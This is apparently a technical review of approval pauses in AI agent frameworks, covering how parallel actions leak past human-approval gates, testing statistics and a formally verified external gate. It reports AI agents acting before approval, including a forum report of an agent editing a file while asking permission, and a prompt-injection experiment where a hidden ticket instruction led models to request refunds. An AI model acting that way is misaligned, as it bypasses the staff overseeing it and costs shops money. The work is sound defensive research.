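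The models produced the pattern in exactly those 215 runs, so the action executed every time the pattern appeared. Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on two other runtimes, where the pattern appeared in 121 and 143 of 300 runs, and the action again executed every time.

He chose tasks that were known to cause trouble, so the overall rate of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use. He also says that the perfect match is less surprising than it looks, because his scripted tests had already shown that the runtime behaves this way. His workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. If the pause had come directly before the consequential call, only the harmless lookups would have run during it, which his contract allows. Two consequential calls in one turn are more worrying, because approval of one may come too late to matter for the other.

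The pattern disappeared on tasks that he had not written. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. None of the 71 batches that included a consequential call also included a read. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time, but GPT-4o put two or more consequential calls together in 9 of its 52 batches that included one, while Claude never did so.

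Khan then gave GPT-4o five jobs that each call for two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. The model requested both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs because they need two actions, but 60 of the 165 τ-bench tasks he examined also need at least two consequential actions in their reference solutions.

All of these models are now behind the frontier, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on current ones. Several 2026 papers report how newer models group their calls. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and counted an average of about 60 tool calls over 15 turns per task, or roughly four calls a turn, but these figures don't separate reads from writes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 made three library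 searches at once in 77% of its search turns, but no model submitted more than one piece of code in a turn. This fits the τ-bench result, although submitting code to a checker is a much milder action than moving money.

A change of settings can also make a model that acts one step at a time start batching its calls. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, GPT-5.5 always batched its calls, while Claude models did so only when the testers enabled a batch tool.

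### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model makes a dangerous request in 3% of runs. The chance that 100 independent runs contain no such request is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%.

A tester who sees 100 clean runs has probably ruled out a fault that occurs in 3% of runs. Such a fault has a 78% chance (0.97⁸) of not appearing in eight runs. A nightly test of eight runs needs 13 nights to reach 100, and nobody can change the agent during that time.

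The same formula gives the highest plausible rate after n clean runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 runs, this is 0.3%. Khan's bound is about 0.4% because he uses the two-sided Wilson interval. With no events, the interval's upper end is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives 0.38% for n = 1,000.

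These bounds still allow many dangerous requests in a large deployment. At 10,000 refund conversations a day, a rate of 0.4% means 40 dangerous requests a day. The 71 clean batches from τ-bench are consistent with a rate of about 4%, the same as Claude's rate in the exposure study. A bound on pooled runs also applies only to the average rate across tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced the pattern in 17 of 1,000 runs, and all 17 came from one task about an invoice.

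Thresholds raise a different difficulty. Take an agent that picks the right tool 90% of the time, and a test that requires seven correct runs out of eight. The agent passes with probability

8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1 + 0.9⁸ ≈ 81%,

so the test fails on about one night in five although nothing has changed. An agent that is right only 70% of the time passes on about one night in four. Red Hat's article says that thresholds are too strict if a test gives such false alarms more than about 5% of the time. Requiring six correct runs instead of seven would bring the good agent's failures down to 4%, at the price of passing the bad one more often.

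A tester can accept such trade-offs when checking whether the agent searched the right database. They make no sense for a safety property, which must hold in every run. A test that allows one wrong run in eight would pass even if the agent issued an unapproved refund in that run.

The same metric name can mean different things. In Red Hat's article, "pass@k" means that enough of the k runs succeed. Zheng and colleagues use Pass@3 in the more common sense, where at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ where all three do. Kimi K3 scored 88% on Pass@3 and 59% on Pass³. Only a measure like Pass³, which requires every attempt to succeed, suits a stop control.

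Model fees limit how many trials a tester can run. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for agents, puts the fees for one trial at between $0.01 and $1.00, so 1,000 runs cost between $10 and $1,000 for each version of the agent. It adapts Wald's sequential test, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To tell a 3% fault rate from a 0.3% one with a 5% chance of error either way, the tester tracks how many times more likely the results are under the 3% rate than under the 0.3% rate. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.97/0.997, and a fault multiplies it by 10. The test ends when the ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. Two faults in the first 60 runs are enough to accept the higher rate, and 108 clean runs in a row are enough to accept the lower one.

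### What the live runs leave open

The probability that an agent does something forbidden is a product:

P(forbidden action) = P(model requests it) × P(runtime executes it, given the request).

Live runs estimate the first factor. A scripted test sets the first factor to 1 and measures the second. For a deterministic runtime and a given request, the second factor is either 0 or 1, so one run is enough.

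Khan's DeepSeek runs show how looking only at the product can mislead a tester. The model completed 300 runs on LangGraph without an unapproved action, on the same workflow that failed every time another model produced the pattern. By the rule of three, those runs would have supported the claim that the agent misbehaves in at most 1% of cases. That claim would have been true of DeepSeek on those tasks, but not after a switch to GPT-4o.

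Donheiser is right that mocked tests examine the scaffolding, but the scaffolding includes approval gates and permission checks. His objection is strong against using scripted tests to show that an agent behaves well, but much weaker against using them to show that a gate works.

Live runs can still mislead about the runtime if the tester records too little. Red Hat's test program has access only to what the agent returns over HTTP. The archive behind *EnvOS* contains the name of every tool call but the outcomes only of `Read` calls, so it doesn't show whether the runtime refused all of Claude Sonnet 5's 1,591 other requests or executed some of them. A live test of a stop control should therefore put a recording dispatcher behind the real model.

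### Turning a live finding into a scripted test

Live runs help the scripted suite most by supplying it with requests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that developers often inspect trajectories while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automated assertions.

In a post on Google's AI developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a user describes a coding agent that asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn, before the user could answer. This is one person's unverified report, and it doesn't show how common the behavior is. But few testers would think to script a reply that both asks for permission and acts, and scripting one for the refund agent takes only a few lines.

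```
# reply copied from the live run, with a fixed call identifier
model = ScriptedModel([
    text "Shall I refund 40 euros?"
      + call issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40, id="c1"),
    text "I have not refunded this order."
])
policy = { look_up_order: allow, issue_refund: ask }

run = Runtime(model, policy, dispatcher).run(message)
assert run.pending == ["c1"]
assert dispatcher.log == []

run.reject("c1")
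assert dispatcher.log == []
assert model.requests[2] contains a rejection of "c1"
```

Before writing the test, the developer should check the policy that applied in the live run. If it allowed refunds without approval, the runtime worked as configured, and the fix is to add a rule. The model's question to the user is only text and does not block any action.

If the policy did require approval, the developer runs the new test on the unrepaired runtime, where it should fail. If it passes, the script omits something that mattered in the live run. For example, the runtime may execute a call before the rest of a streamed reply arrives, while the scripted model delivers the whole reply at once. In that case, the developer needs to replay the provider's original HTTP response, with its pieces in the same order.

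Once the test fails for the right reason, the developer repairs the runtime and adds close variants. One variant puts the call before the question, and another has the customer answer "yes" in the chat, which must not count as approval by the shop's staff. A matching test approves the call and requires exactly one refund.

The nightly live runs can keep counting how often the model sends such a reply. The scripted test should stay in the suite even if that count falls to zero, because changing the hosting route raised Llama's rate on one task from at most 2% to 90%.

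## The case for enforcing controls outside the framework and proving them

A scripted test can show that a runtime paid out a refund during an approval pause, but the framework's maintainers have to fix the fault, and the fix has to reach every version in use and be kept in later releases. Khan concludes that operators should not depend on the framework to withhold actions at all. If its scheduler fails, a check inside the same control flow may fail too. He would require permission for each consequential action from a small separate program whose logic is simple enough to prove correct.

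Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor, an idea that Khan traces to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Tether* (2026) applies the idea to another kind of rule, such as keeping secret data out of the agent's context. Its policy engine monitors the agent from outside, and a proof covers sequences of actions of any length. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

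### How SoundGate admits an action

Khan's program, SoundGate, is written in Rust and normally runs as its own process. The developer wraps each tool that acts on the outside world in 22 lines of Python. The wrapper submits the action to the gate and calls the payment service only if the gate returns "release".

The gate identifies an action by its run and a key. The key names the logical action, such as `refund:1182`, and has to stay the same if the runtime repeats the call. A flag states whether the action needs approval. In outline, the logic is:

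```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled or closed:   refuse (cancelled)
    if (run, key) is released:       refuse (duplicate)
    if (run, key) is rejected:       refuse (rejected)
    if (run, key) is pending:        hold
    if needs_approval:               mark as pending, hold
    otherwise:                       mark as released, release

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is cancelled or closed:   refuse (cancelled)
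    if (run, key) is released:       refuse (duplicate)
    if (run, key) is not pending:    refuse
    if approved:                     mark as released, release
    otherwise:                       mark as rejected, refuse

cancel(run):
    mark the run as cancelled, drop its pending actions
```

The gate checks for cancellation first, so an approval that arrives after a cancellation releases nothing. An operator can also close a finished run, which lets the gate delete the run's individual records and refuse anything that later arrives from that run.

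Khan argues that a gate can stop actions that slip past the framework's pause because the two controls sit at different levels. The pause holds one branch of the program, but the scheduler may run another branch in the meantime. The gate is a wrapper inside the tool, directly before the payment request, so any branch that calls the tool has to pass through it. This holds only under complete mediation, meaning that every route to a consequential action passes through the gate.

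### One refund through the gate

Suppose the refund agent handles order 1182 in run 7, and the shop requires approval for refunds.

| Event | Answer from the gate | Record for the refund | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper submits the refund | Hold | Pending | 0 |
| The model repeats its request before anyone has decided | Hold | Pending, still one entry | 0 |
| A member of staff approves | Release | Released | 1 |
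| The resumed runtime calls the tool again | Refuse as duplicate | Released | 1 |
| Somebody cancels the run, and a leftover thread submits the refund | Refuse as cancelled | Released, run cancelled | 1 |

If the staff member rejects the refund, the gate blocks it even if an approval arrives later. If someone cancels the run while the refund is pending, the gate drops the request and blocks any new submission from that run.

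With the key `refund:1182`, the gate treats a second partial refund on the same order in the same run as a duplicate, and the customer doesn't get it. But the gate can't detect repeats if every attempt gets a new key. Khan also suggests computing the key from the arguments, which separates a refund of 40 euros from one of 15.

A second reason to prefer that kind of key is that the gate's definition of an action contains no amount, so its proofs don't establish that the shop pays the amount the staff member saw. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) reports a related weakness in a different system, where 12 of 120 test cases ended in an unsafe action when approvals were no longer tied to one exact attempt.

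A crash can also prevent an approved refund from being paid. Suppose the gate has written the release to disk, but the machine fails before the wrapper receives it. When the wrapper submits the refund again, the gate rejects it as a duplicate, although no money has moved. This satisfies Khan's contract, which requires only that each action execute at most once. Someone at the shop has to notice the missing refund and issue it under another key.

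### Serialize, leak or ask

Khan supports the design with an argument about any runtime that executes branches in parallel. It makes two assumptions:

- A1: Two or more branches of one step can run at the same time, and each can complete its actions independently.
- A2: An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and nobody can deliver a decision until the step has returned control to its caller.

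Suppose one branch waits for approval while a sibling branch is about to act. Under these assumptions, the sibling can reach its commit point before the decision. If nothing delays its action until the decision, the action executes during the pause, which is a leak. If the step's own scheduler imposes the delay, branches that act have to queue behind the approval, so the runtime has serialized them. The only other way to delay the action is through a component outside that schedule that must be checked before each action commits, which Khan calls an admission point.

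The three cases cover the possibilities almost by definition, so the argument depends on its assumptions. A1 fails for any runtime that executes one call at a time. For example, the agent supplied with τ-bench discards every tool call in a turn except the first. A developer can also design a workflow so that nothing runs in parallel with the approval. The workflow for policy questions in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) does this. It drafts an answer, scores its risk, pauses for a reviewer if the risk is high, and only then finalizes the decision.

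A2 fails if the runtime settles all approvals before it starts any call. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that executes tool calls in batches after they have passed permission checks and confirmation. If it waits for every confirmation in a batch before starting any call, it is an example of the serializing case, which Khan says none of his six frameworks uses.

He presents the loss of parallelism as the drawback of that choice. His τ-bench runs suggest that the loss is often small, because few turns contained more than one action, and a runtime can let lookups continue while actions wait. The loss is greater for jobs that consist of two independent actions.

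Even an admission point doesn't stop every sibling action. SoundGate immediately releases any action that arrives without the approval flag, even while another action from the same run is pending. If the shop hasn't marked e-mails as needing approval and the agent sends "Your refund is on its way" from a parallel branch, the message goes out before the staff member decides on the refund. A proof about the gate can't show that the shop should have set the flag.

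As Khan acknowledges, the argument also doesn't establish where the admission point should go. A framework could build one into its own tool boundary, roughly as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes. Its runtime stores the complete call with its parameters, gives the agent an identifier for the pending request and lets it continue with other tasks. After approval, the runtime resumes the stored call, so the parameters can't change in between. Khan's reasons for an external gate are practical. An operator can install it without waiting for the framework's maintainers, use the same one with several frameworks and keep it through framework upgrades.

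### What the proofs cover

The proofs start from an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the gate can reach. It requires that no action is both released and rejected, that every pending action is still undecided, and that a closed run keeps no records of individual actions. Khan checked the invariant in several ways, which apply to different objects.

The first is a deductive proof with Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Khan wrote a simplified model of the gate whose transitions follow the real code line by line, and Verus confirmed that every transition preserves the required properties. The proof covers all inputs, but only when requests arrive one after another. It also applies only to the model, and leaves out the hash maps and sets from Rust's standard library that the deployed gate uses to store its records. Khan tried to analyse the deployed code itself with Kani,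 another verification tool, but the search never got past the library's internals to the gate's logic.

The second method is model checking, in which a program generates every reachable state of a model and tests the invariant in each. Khan described the gate in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems, and used its checker, TLC, to explore all orders in which clients could submit, decide, cancel and close. The largest search, with four runs and three keys per run, visited 74,805,201 distinct states in about 29 minutes and found no violation. TLC stores a short fingerprint of each state, so it could miss a state whose fingerprint matches another's. It estimated the chance of such a collision at about 0.2%.

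That number is less formidable than it looks, because it equals 93⁴, and 93 seems to be the number of possible states of one run with three keys. In an open run, each key can be new, pending, released or rejected, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. A cancelled run has no pending actions, which leaves 3³ = 27. A closed run keeps no records of its actions, so it adds only two states, presumably for whether somebody cancelled it first, and the total is 93. The same sum for two keys gives 4² + 3² + 2 = 27, and Khan's smallest search, with two runs, found 27² = 729 states.

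So the runs don't affect one another, and a fifth would multiply the count without adding a new kind of situation. This independence is worth checking because, in a design that identified actions by key alone, a rejection in one run would block an action with the same key in another.

A finite search does not directly cover a thousand runs, so Khan used TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, on the same specification. The proof shows that the initial state satisfies the invariant and that each operation preserves it, for any number of runs and keys. By induction, every reachable state satisfies it. All 68 steps of the proof passed.

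### From the model to the running code

The proofs and the TLC search would be of little use if the deployed program behaved differently from the models. Khan checked for such differences with differential testing. He translated the Verus model into a program that can run, sent identical random sequences of operations to this program and to the deployed gate, and compared their answers and records after every operation. The test ran 12 million operations in 200,000 sequences and found no difference.

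This is evidence that the code corresponds to the model, though Khan is careful not to call it a proof. The test sampled sequences over eight runs with six keys each, so it could have missed a fault that appears only after a longer or more unusual history. By the rule of three, 12 million operations without a disagreement put the rate of disagreement below about 2.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to operations sampled the same way, and it assumes they are independent, though each depends on the ones before it. Counting whole sequences instead gives a bound of 1.5 in 100,000 sequences.

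Agreement between the two programs also doesn't show that Khan understood what an operator wants from a cancellation. If Khan wrote the same misunderstanding into both, they would still agree.

For a very small gate, he could compare every case instead of sampling. With two runs and two keys, there are 729 states and 20 possible operations, so the test tried all 14,580 combinations and again found no difference. It would still miss a bug that appears only with a third key.

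All these comparisons run operations one at a time. Loom, the tool that tries every interleaving of threads, gives some evidence of how the deployed code behaves under concurrency. In one scenario, two threads decide the same pending action, and exactly one of them must receive a release. In another, a cancellation races with a late submission from the same run. The three Loom tests passed, but they involve only two threads. When Khan inserted five faults into the gate, the complete comparison caught four. The fifth matters only when a decision races with a cancellation, and Loom caught it.

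The checking also found mistakes that Khan hadn't planted. An early version held an action that needed approval, then released it if the wrapper submitted it again without the flag. The old entry stayed pending, so a later approval released the action a second time. A randomized test found this, and Khan fixed it by returning "hold" when a pending action is submitted again, as in the fourth line of `submit` above. The pseudocode in his paper still lacks that line, so a developer who copied it would recreate the bug. Model checking found a second fault, in which rejecting an action after its release marked it as both released and rejected.

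### Costs and limits

When Khan routed every consequential action in his live LangGraph runs through the gate, none executed during the pause, compared with 215 without it. To test whether the gate also blocks legitimate work, he ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with it and 20 without, and approved every action immediately. The gate released all 20 actions the agent submitted.

The task result differed in eight of the 20 pairs. In three of these, the agent succeeded only with the gate. A gate that approves an action can't cause that, so Khan attributes the differences to variation in the models. That is plausible, but 20 actions is a small sample. If the gate wrongly refused one legitimate action in ten, a test of 20 actions would still show no refusals 12% of the time.

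In that experiment the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per action, too little to notice in a conversation of more than half a minute. Under different conditions, Khan also reports about 12,000 admissions a second in durable mode, where the gate writes each decision to disk before answering. That rate needed 128 clients at once, which let the gate save many decisions in one write. On his workstation, a single client in durable mode waited about 10 milliseconds per admission and completed 124 a second. A delay of 1.1 or 10 milliseconds is negligible for refunds that wait minutes for a person.

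Most of the work is in finding the tools. The wrapper is short, but a developer has to locate every function in a codebase that can send, pay or delete something.

The gate can't undo an action it has released. If a payment needs two requests, one to reserve the money and one to collect it, the gate can check each separately. But if staff approve the first and reject the second, the reservation stands until somebody cancels it.

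The gate also doesn't ensure that anyone decides. A pending refund can wait forever, and if the gate is down, the wrapper refuses every action until the gate is back up. Khan's remedy for an absent approver is a separate timer that sends an ordinary rejection when a deadline passes. The proofs already allow rejections at any moment, so the timer can't break the safety properties, though it can turn down a refund the customer deserved.

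Each decision carries a code computed from a secret, which prevents another program from forging an approval. The gate does not check whether the decision is wise, so if a hurried employee approves a fraudulent refund, the approval is still valid.

Some developers would therefore check the result as well. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares an operation's actual changes with the approved ones before letting the workflow continue. On 12 business tasks, it accepted all the clean runs and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and inserted fault.

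### Repairs inside the framework

Other developers would rather make the framework itself reliable. *SemaClaw* (2026) argues that waiting for a person must be a basic operation of the harness, and that the harness must keep the session intact however long approval takes. An external gate can block an action, but it can't preserve the agent's place in its task.

Khan's measurements show that sound designs are possible. Three of the six frameworks he tested, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's agent kit, didn't repeat completed actions after a pause. OpenAI's kit also rejects timeouts on a kind of tool that it couldn't reliably stop. These frameworks failed other probes, but the three-way argument doesn't rule out their maintainers fixing those failures.

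One of Khan's arguments for an external barrier is weaker than he suggests. He gave four models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. In 121 of 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside harmless lookups, and each time the framework executed it during the approval pause. With the gate, no refund went out. The experiment shows that the shop needs a barrier that works even when a customer is hostile. But it compares the gate with an unrepaired framework, so it doesn't favour the gate over an equally effective repair inside the framework.

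The best evidence for internal repairs comes from Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They tested whether runtimes stop rejected actions and complete approved ones. CrewAI, an agent framework, stopped all 672 rejected actions but completed only 336 of the 672 approved ones. After a pause in a workflow with parallel branches, it recorded the approval but failed to schedule the approved step again. When the researchers fixed this scheduling in a copy of CrewAI's source, all 672 approved actions were completed. The cases are variations on 42 proposals, so the 50% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often approved actions fail in ordinary use.

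SoundGate could not have helped there because the lost actions never reached a tool, so no wrapper would have submitted them to the gate. A shop with that fault would see no safety violations, but its customers would still be waiting for refunds that staff had approved. Only a change to the runtime can fix the fault, and tests will miss it unless they require the approved refund to arrive.

Deng and colleagues also found failures that support checking at the action itself. They examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes, and could compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. Four carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post without reading the decision. The fault was in the workflows, so a sound runtime would still have executed them. A gate that received the rejection would have refused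 those three actions. In the fourth, the rejection branch wrote the status "Approved" into a record. A gate that receives only the key of that update, and not its content, might well let it through.

A gate is also software that somebody has to configure, connect and test. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) studied cases where an operator withdraws an agent's permission and the revocation message has to reach several enforcement points. In one experiment, the policy engines denied all 225 calls once the message had reached both of them. In another, where delivery was incomplete, the agents changed files or database records 145 times across 16 of 20 runs.

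SoundGate avoids part of this problem because one gate handles all the actions of a run, but the gate still has to receive the cancellation. Khan's contract forbids any action after the caller has seen the stop, while the gate refuses actions only after the cancellation reaches it. If the runtime tells the caller first and the gate second, a refund can go out in between. The proofs don't cover the order of these two messages, because it depends on code outside the gate. A scripted test can cover it by delaying the message to the gate, submitting a refund and checking the log at the payment service.

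No independent team appears to have repeated Khan's measurements of SoundGate. He designed the contract, the probes and the gate, and ran the checks on several machines himself. Deng and colleagues did the closest work, on LangGraph and OpenAI's kit, but they tested whether approved actions complete. CrewAI appears in both studies, though Khan excluded it from his approval tests because the feature he examined prompts for feedback only after a tool has run. His code is public and the gate is available as a package, so another team could repeat the tests without rebuilding them.

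## Does an approval pause hold back actions that run in parallel?

Khan found that in five runtimes, an action in one branch of a run executed while another branch was waiting for a person's approval. He calls this a sibling leak and uses it to argue for an external gate. A test program of about a dozen lines can demonstrate the leak without a model. Developers disagree about whether it is a fault because they differ on what a pause should stop.

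### A probe without a model

Khan calls his test programs probes. Each is the smallest workflow that can show one kind of violation, with plain functions in place of models and tools. The sketch below follows his description of the approval probe, with a refund as the action, but is not his code.

```
1   log = []

2   def ask_approval():
3       log.append("approval requested")
4       return pause("Refund order 1182?")

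5   def issue_refund():
6       log.append("refund paid")

7   workflow = start -> [ask_approval, issue_refund]

8   result = workflow.run()
9   assert result.is_waiting_for_approval
10  violated = (log == ["approval requested", "refund paid"])

11  workflow.resume("reject")
```

Line 1 creates the event log. Lines 2 to 4 are the approval gate, which records the request and then calls the runtime's own pause function, the code under test. Lines 5 and 6 stand in for the refund tool. Its only log entry marks the commit point, when the refund counts as paid. Line 7 connects both functions to the start of the workflow, so neither has to wait for the other.

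Line 8 runs the workflow until the runtime returns control to the caller. Line 9 checks that the runtime paused, since otherwise a missing refund would prove nothing. Line 10 is the violation predicate. Khan fixed each predicate before running the probe, so he couldn't choose the criterion after seeing the result. Line 11 rejects the refund.

With the caller's own actions added, the two possible sequences up to the rejection are:

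```
Runtime that holds the refund      Runtime that leaks
approval requested                 approval requested
caller learns of the pause         refund paid
caller rejects                     caller learns of the pause
                                   caller rejects
```

In the second sequence, nobody could have rejected the refund in time. The runtime returns control only after every branch of the step has finished or paused, and by then the refund has gone through. Khan tested this on LangGraph with five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, running the workflow 20 times at each. The action executed during the pause in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, the parallel branch sent a real HTTP request to a local server, and the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the test program's scripted rejection.

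### Results for six frameworks

| Runtime and version | What runs in parallel | Action during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Nodes in the same step of a graph | Executed |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | The same | Executed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (llama-index-core 0.14.23) | Steps that respond to events | Executed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (agent-framework-core 1.10.0) | Branches that receive messages | Executed |
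| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Tool calls from one model reply | Executed |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not applicable | Not counted |

CrewAI isn't counted because it has no gate before a tool runs. In the OpenAI kit, the parallel actions come from the model's reply, so Khan used a scripted model that always returned both calls. The result therefore shows how the kit executes such a reply but doesn't measure how often a model sends one.

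Khan repeated the probes in at least three environments and got the same verdicts each time. He also tested two adjacent releases of LangGraph. The two LangGraph editions share a design, so the five leaks come from four independent designs. He leaves open whether the leaks have a common cause, either in how developers think about approval or in the underlying task-handling libraries.

These are one researcher's results for particular versions. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, already documents a feature that requires version 1.2.12. A team that relies on any of these runtimes should run the probe on its own version and again after each upgrade.

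### Which actions escape the pause

LangGraph executes a graph in rounds called supersteps. In each superstep, it starts every node whose input is ready and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next round. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows from fixed seeds and ran them on LangGraph to find out which actions an approval pause fails to hold back.

Each workflow was a tree of three to eight nodes. One randomly chosen node was the approval gate, one to three nodes performed actions, and the rest only read data. Before running the workflow, the program classified every action by its position relative to the gate.

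| Position of the action | Executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same superstep as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

There were no exceptions in any group. Actions on the path to the gate, or in an earlier superstep, ran before the approval pause began, so it does not hold them back.

When a node pauses, LangGraph lets the current superstep finish but doesn't start another. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval in one branch while a second branch checks the stock and then ships a replacement teapot. The stock check shares a superstep with the approval request, so it runs despite the pause, but the shipment belongs to the next superstep and waits. If a developer removes the stock check, the shipment moves up one superstep and goes out while the staff member is still deciding.

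A user's trace in the LangChain forum thread *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph* shows the same pattern. The pausing node and its neighbour ran in one superstep, and the later nodes ran only after the user resumed the graph.

An action in a later superstep waits for the decision but doesn't necessarily depend on it, because a rejection also resumes the run. In the example, the shipment doesn't depend on the decision, so the teapot would go out even after a rejection unless the developer adds a check. A test that checks the log only during the pause would miss this. It should let the run finish after the rejection and check the log again.

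Nested graphs could let more actions run during an approval pause. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* explains that a nested graph keeps its own supersteps, while the outer graph treats the whole nested graph as part of one superstep. If a nested graph runs in parallel with an approval gate, an action several steps inside it would probably execute during the pause. The sweep doesn't settle this because its workflows were simple trees. They also had no joins, where several branches lead into one node.

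Khan ran the sweep only on LangGraph, where the user defines the shape of the graph. For the other designs, he would have had to write a dispatcher that translated random graphs into events or tool calls, and the test would have measured his dispatcher as well as the runtime.

### Was the refund ever supposed to wait?

In the probe, the gate is in one branch and the refund is in another. A framework developer could reply that nobody put the refund behind the gate, so the runtime did what the workflow specified. This reply applies especially to the OpenAI result. According to OpenAI's guide for the JavaScript edition of its kit, a call that needs approval doesn't execute until someone has decided on it. In the probe, the call that executed during the pause was a parallel call, not the one awaiting approval.

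Khan bases his answer on what an operator means by requiring approval, rather than on how the runtime schedules tasks. He claims only that an irreversible action should wait if the operator has asked for approval, not that parallel branches should always block one another.

Some vendors' wording supports his reading. LangChain says interrupts let developers "pause graph execution", which suggests the whole graph rather than one branch. In its JavaScript documentation, LangChain recommends interrupts for API calls, database changes and financial transactions. OpenAI writes that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Letta, which makes another agent framework, says the agent "immediately pauses" when it tries to call a protected tool. Outsiders have understood LangGraph the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the graph saves its state, pauses and returns control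 to the caller until a person has reviewed it.

Other vendors promise less about what an approval pause holds back. The Strands Agents documentation states that all tools running concurrently will execute, even if one of them requests approval. OpenRouter describes each type of tool in its kit separately: "Regular tools always execute. Manual tools always pause." OpenAI's JavaScript guide says the run pauses at the end of the turn, so a careful reader could have predicted that the other calls in the turn would run first. Khan reports that he found no framework documentation telling developers that parallel actions continue during an approval pause, but Strands, which he didn't test, does document this.

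Khan also cites LangGraph's issue tracker as evidence that the maintainers themselves expect a pause to hold everything back. One maintainer opened an issue about nodes with two pending approvals, where answering one makes the node run again because the runtime doesn't store which approval the answer belongs to. The issue is still open as an enhancement. A merged change fixes the case of a single approval, and in January 2026 the maintainers closed three related bugs together.

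The issue concerns how answers are matched to approvals, and a maintainer could want that fixed without thinking that an ungated action should wait. Khan collected 13 public reports of failed stop controls, five of them about parallel approvals. He acknowledges that none of those five users reported an action executing while they were deciding. Operators may not notice when this happens, because a refund sent too early looks much like an approved one, but that is a guess.

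At least one exchange, however, suggests that an approval pause does not hold back parallel actions. In the LangChain forum thread *Getting Multiple Interrupts at the same time from graph*, a user expected the graph to stop at the first of two approval requests but received both at once. Someone replied that this was probably how it should work.

The objection is therefore strong for a framework such as Strands, whose documentation openly describes the behaviour, and weaker for LangGraph, whose documentation describes pausing the graph. But if a refund went out before anyone approved it, the shop has lost the money whether or not the vendor promised to hold it back.

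### One log, three verdicts

A tester can avoid most of this dispute by writing down what the pause should stop. At least three contracts are reasonable. Under a per-call contract, each call that needs approval waits for its own decision, and all other calls may run. Under a run-wide contract, no consequential action in the run executes before the decision, though lookups may continue. Under a whole-batch contract, no call from the same model reply executes before the decision.

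Suppose the refund agent asks for approval and something else from the same reply executes during the pause:

| Executed during the pause | Per-call | Run-wide | Whole-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| An e-mail, "Your refund is on its way", not marked for approval | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A second refund, marked for approval | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The runtime behaves the same way in every row, so the verdict depends only on the contract. The TypeScript edition of Strands Agents lets developers choose between two of these contracts. They can intercept individual calls before they run, or the whole batch before any of its calls run.

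Khan also ran a wait for approval in parallel with an action on Temporal, software that saves the progress of long-running programs. The action executed before any decision, as it had on LangGraph. But Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

The wording of his approval clause is also open to dispute. The clause covers only "gated" effects, while the probe's violation predicate covers any action in the parallel branch. The two agree if the operator regards that action as gated, but disagree if only actions marked in the code count as gated. His external gate checks only for that mark.

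The run-wide contract usually makes sense for a refund, and a shop can often meet it with per-call controls by putting every consequential tool behind its own approval. LangChain describes how to place the pause inside the tool function, so that it applies wherever the agent calls the tool. A refund in a parallel branch would then pause for approval before any money is paid.

The test for this design differs from Khan's probe. Each branch contains a tool with its own pause, and the log must stay empty until someone approves or rejects an action. The tester then approves one action, rejects the other and checks that only the approved one executes. LangChain tells developers to pair each answer with the identifier of its approval request when they resume several at once. The test should therefore give the answers in both orders, to catch a runtime that matches them to requests by position.

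### Two short branches have 70 orders

One failing run is enough to prove that a runtime can let a parallel action through during an approval pause, but a passing run proves less because it covers only one order of events.

Even the probe's result depends on which branch runs first. If `issue_refund` runs first, the log reads "refund paid", then "approval requested". Line 10 reports no violation because the refund was paid before the pause began, even though the runtime may do nothing to hold back parallel actions. The tester can remove this ambiguity by making `issue_refund` wait until the log contains the approval request. A deadline on that wait keeps the test from hanging if the runtime never starts the other branch.

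More complicated faults depend on finer differences. Suppose a staff member approves one refund for order 1182 and two branches of the run both try to pay it. Each branch has four steps:

1. Read the refund request.
2. Check that nobody has used the approval.
3. Pay the refund.
4. Mark the approval as used.

The steps within each branch keep their order, but the runtime may switch between branches after any step. The number of possible orders is

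8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

A third branch of the same length raises it to

12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650.

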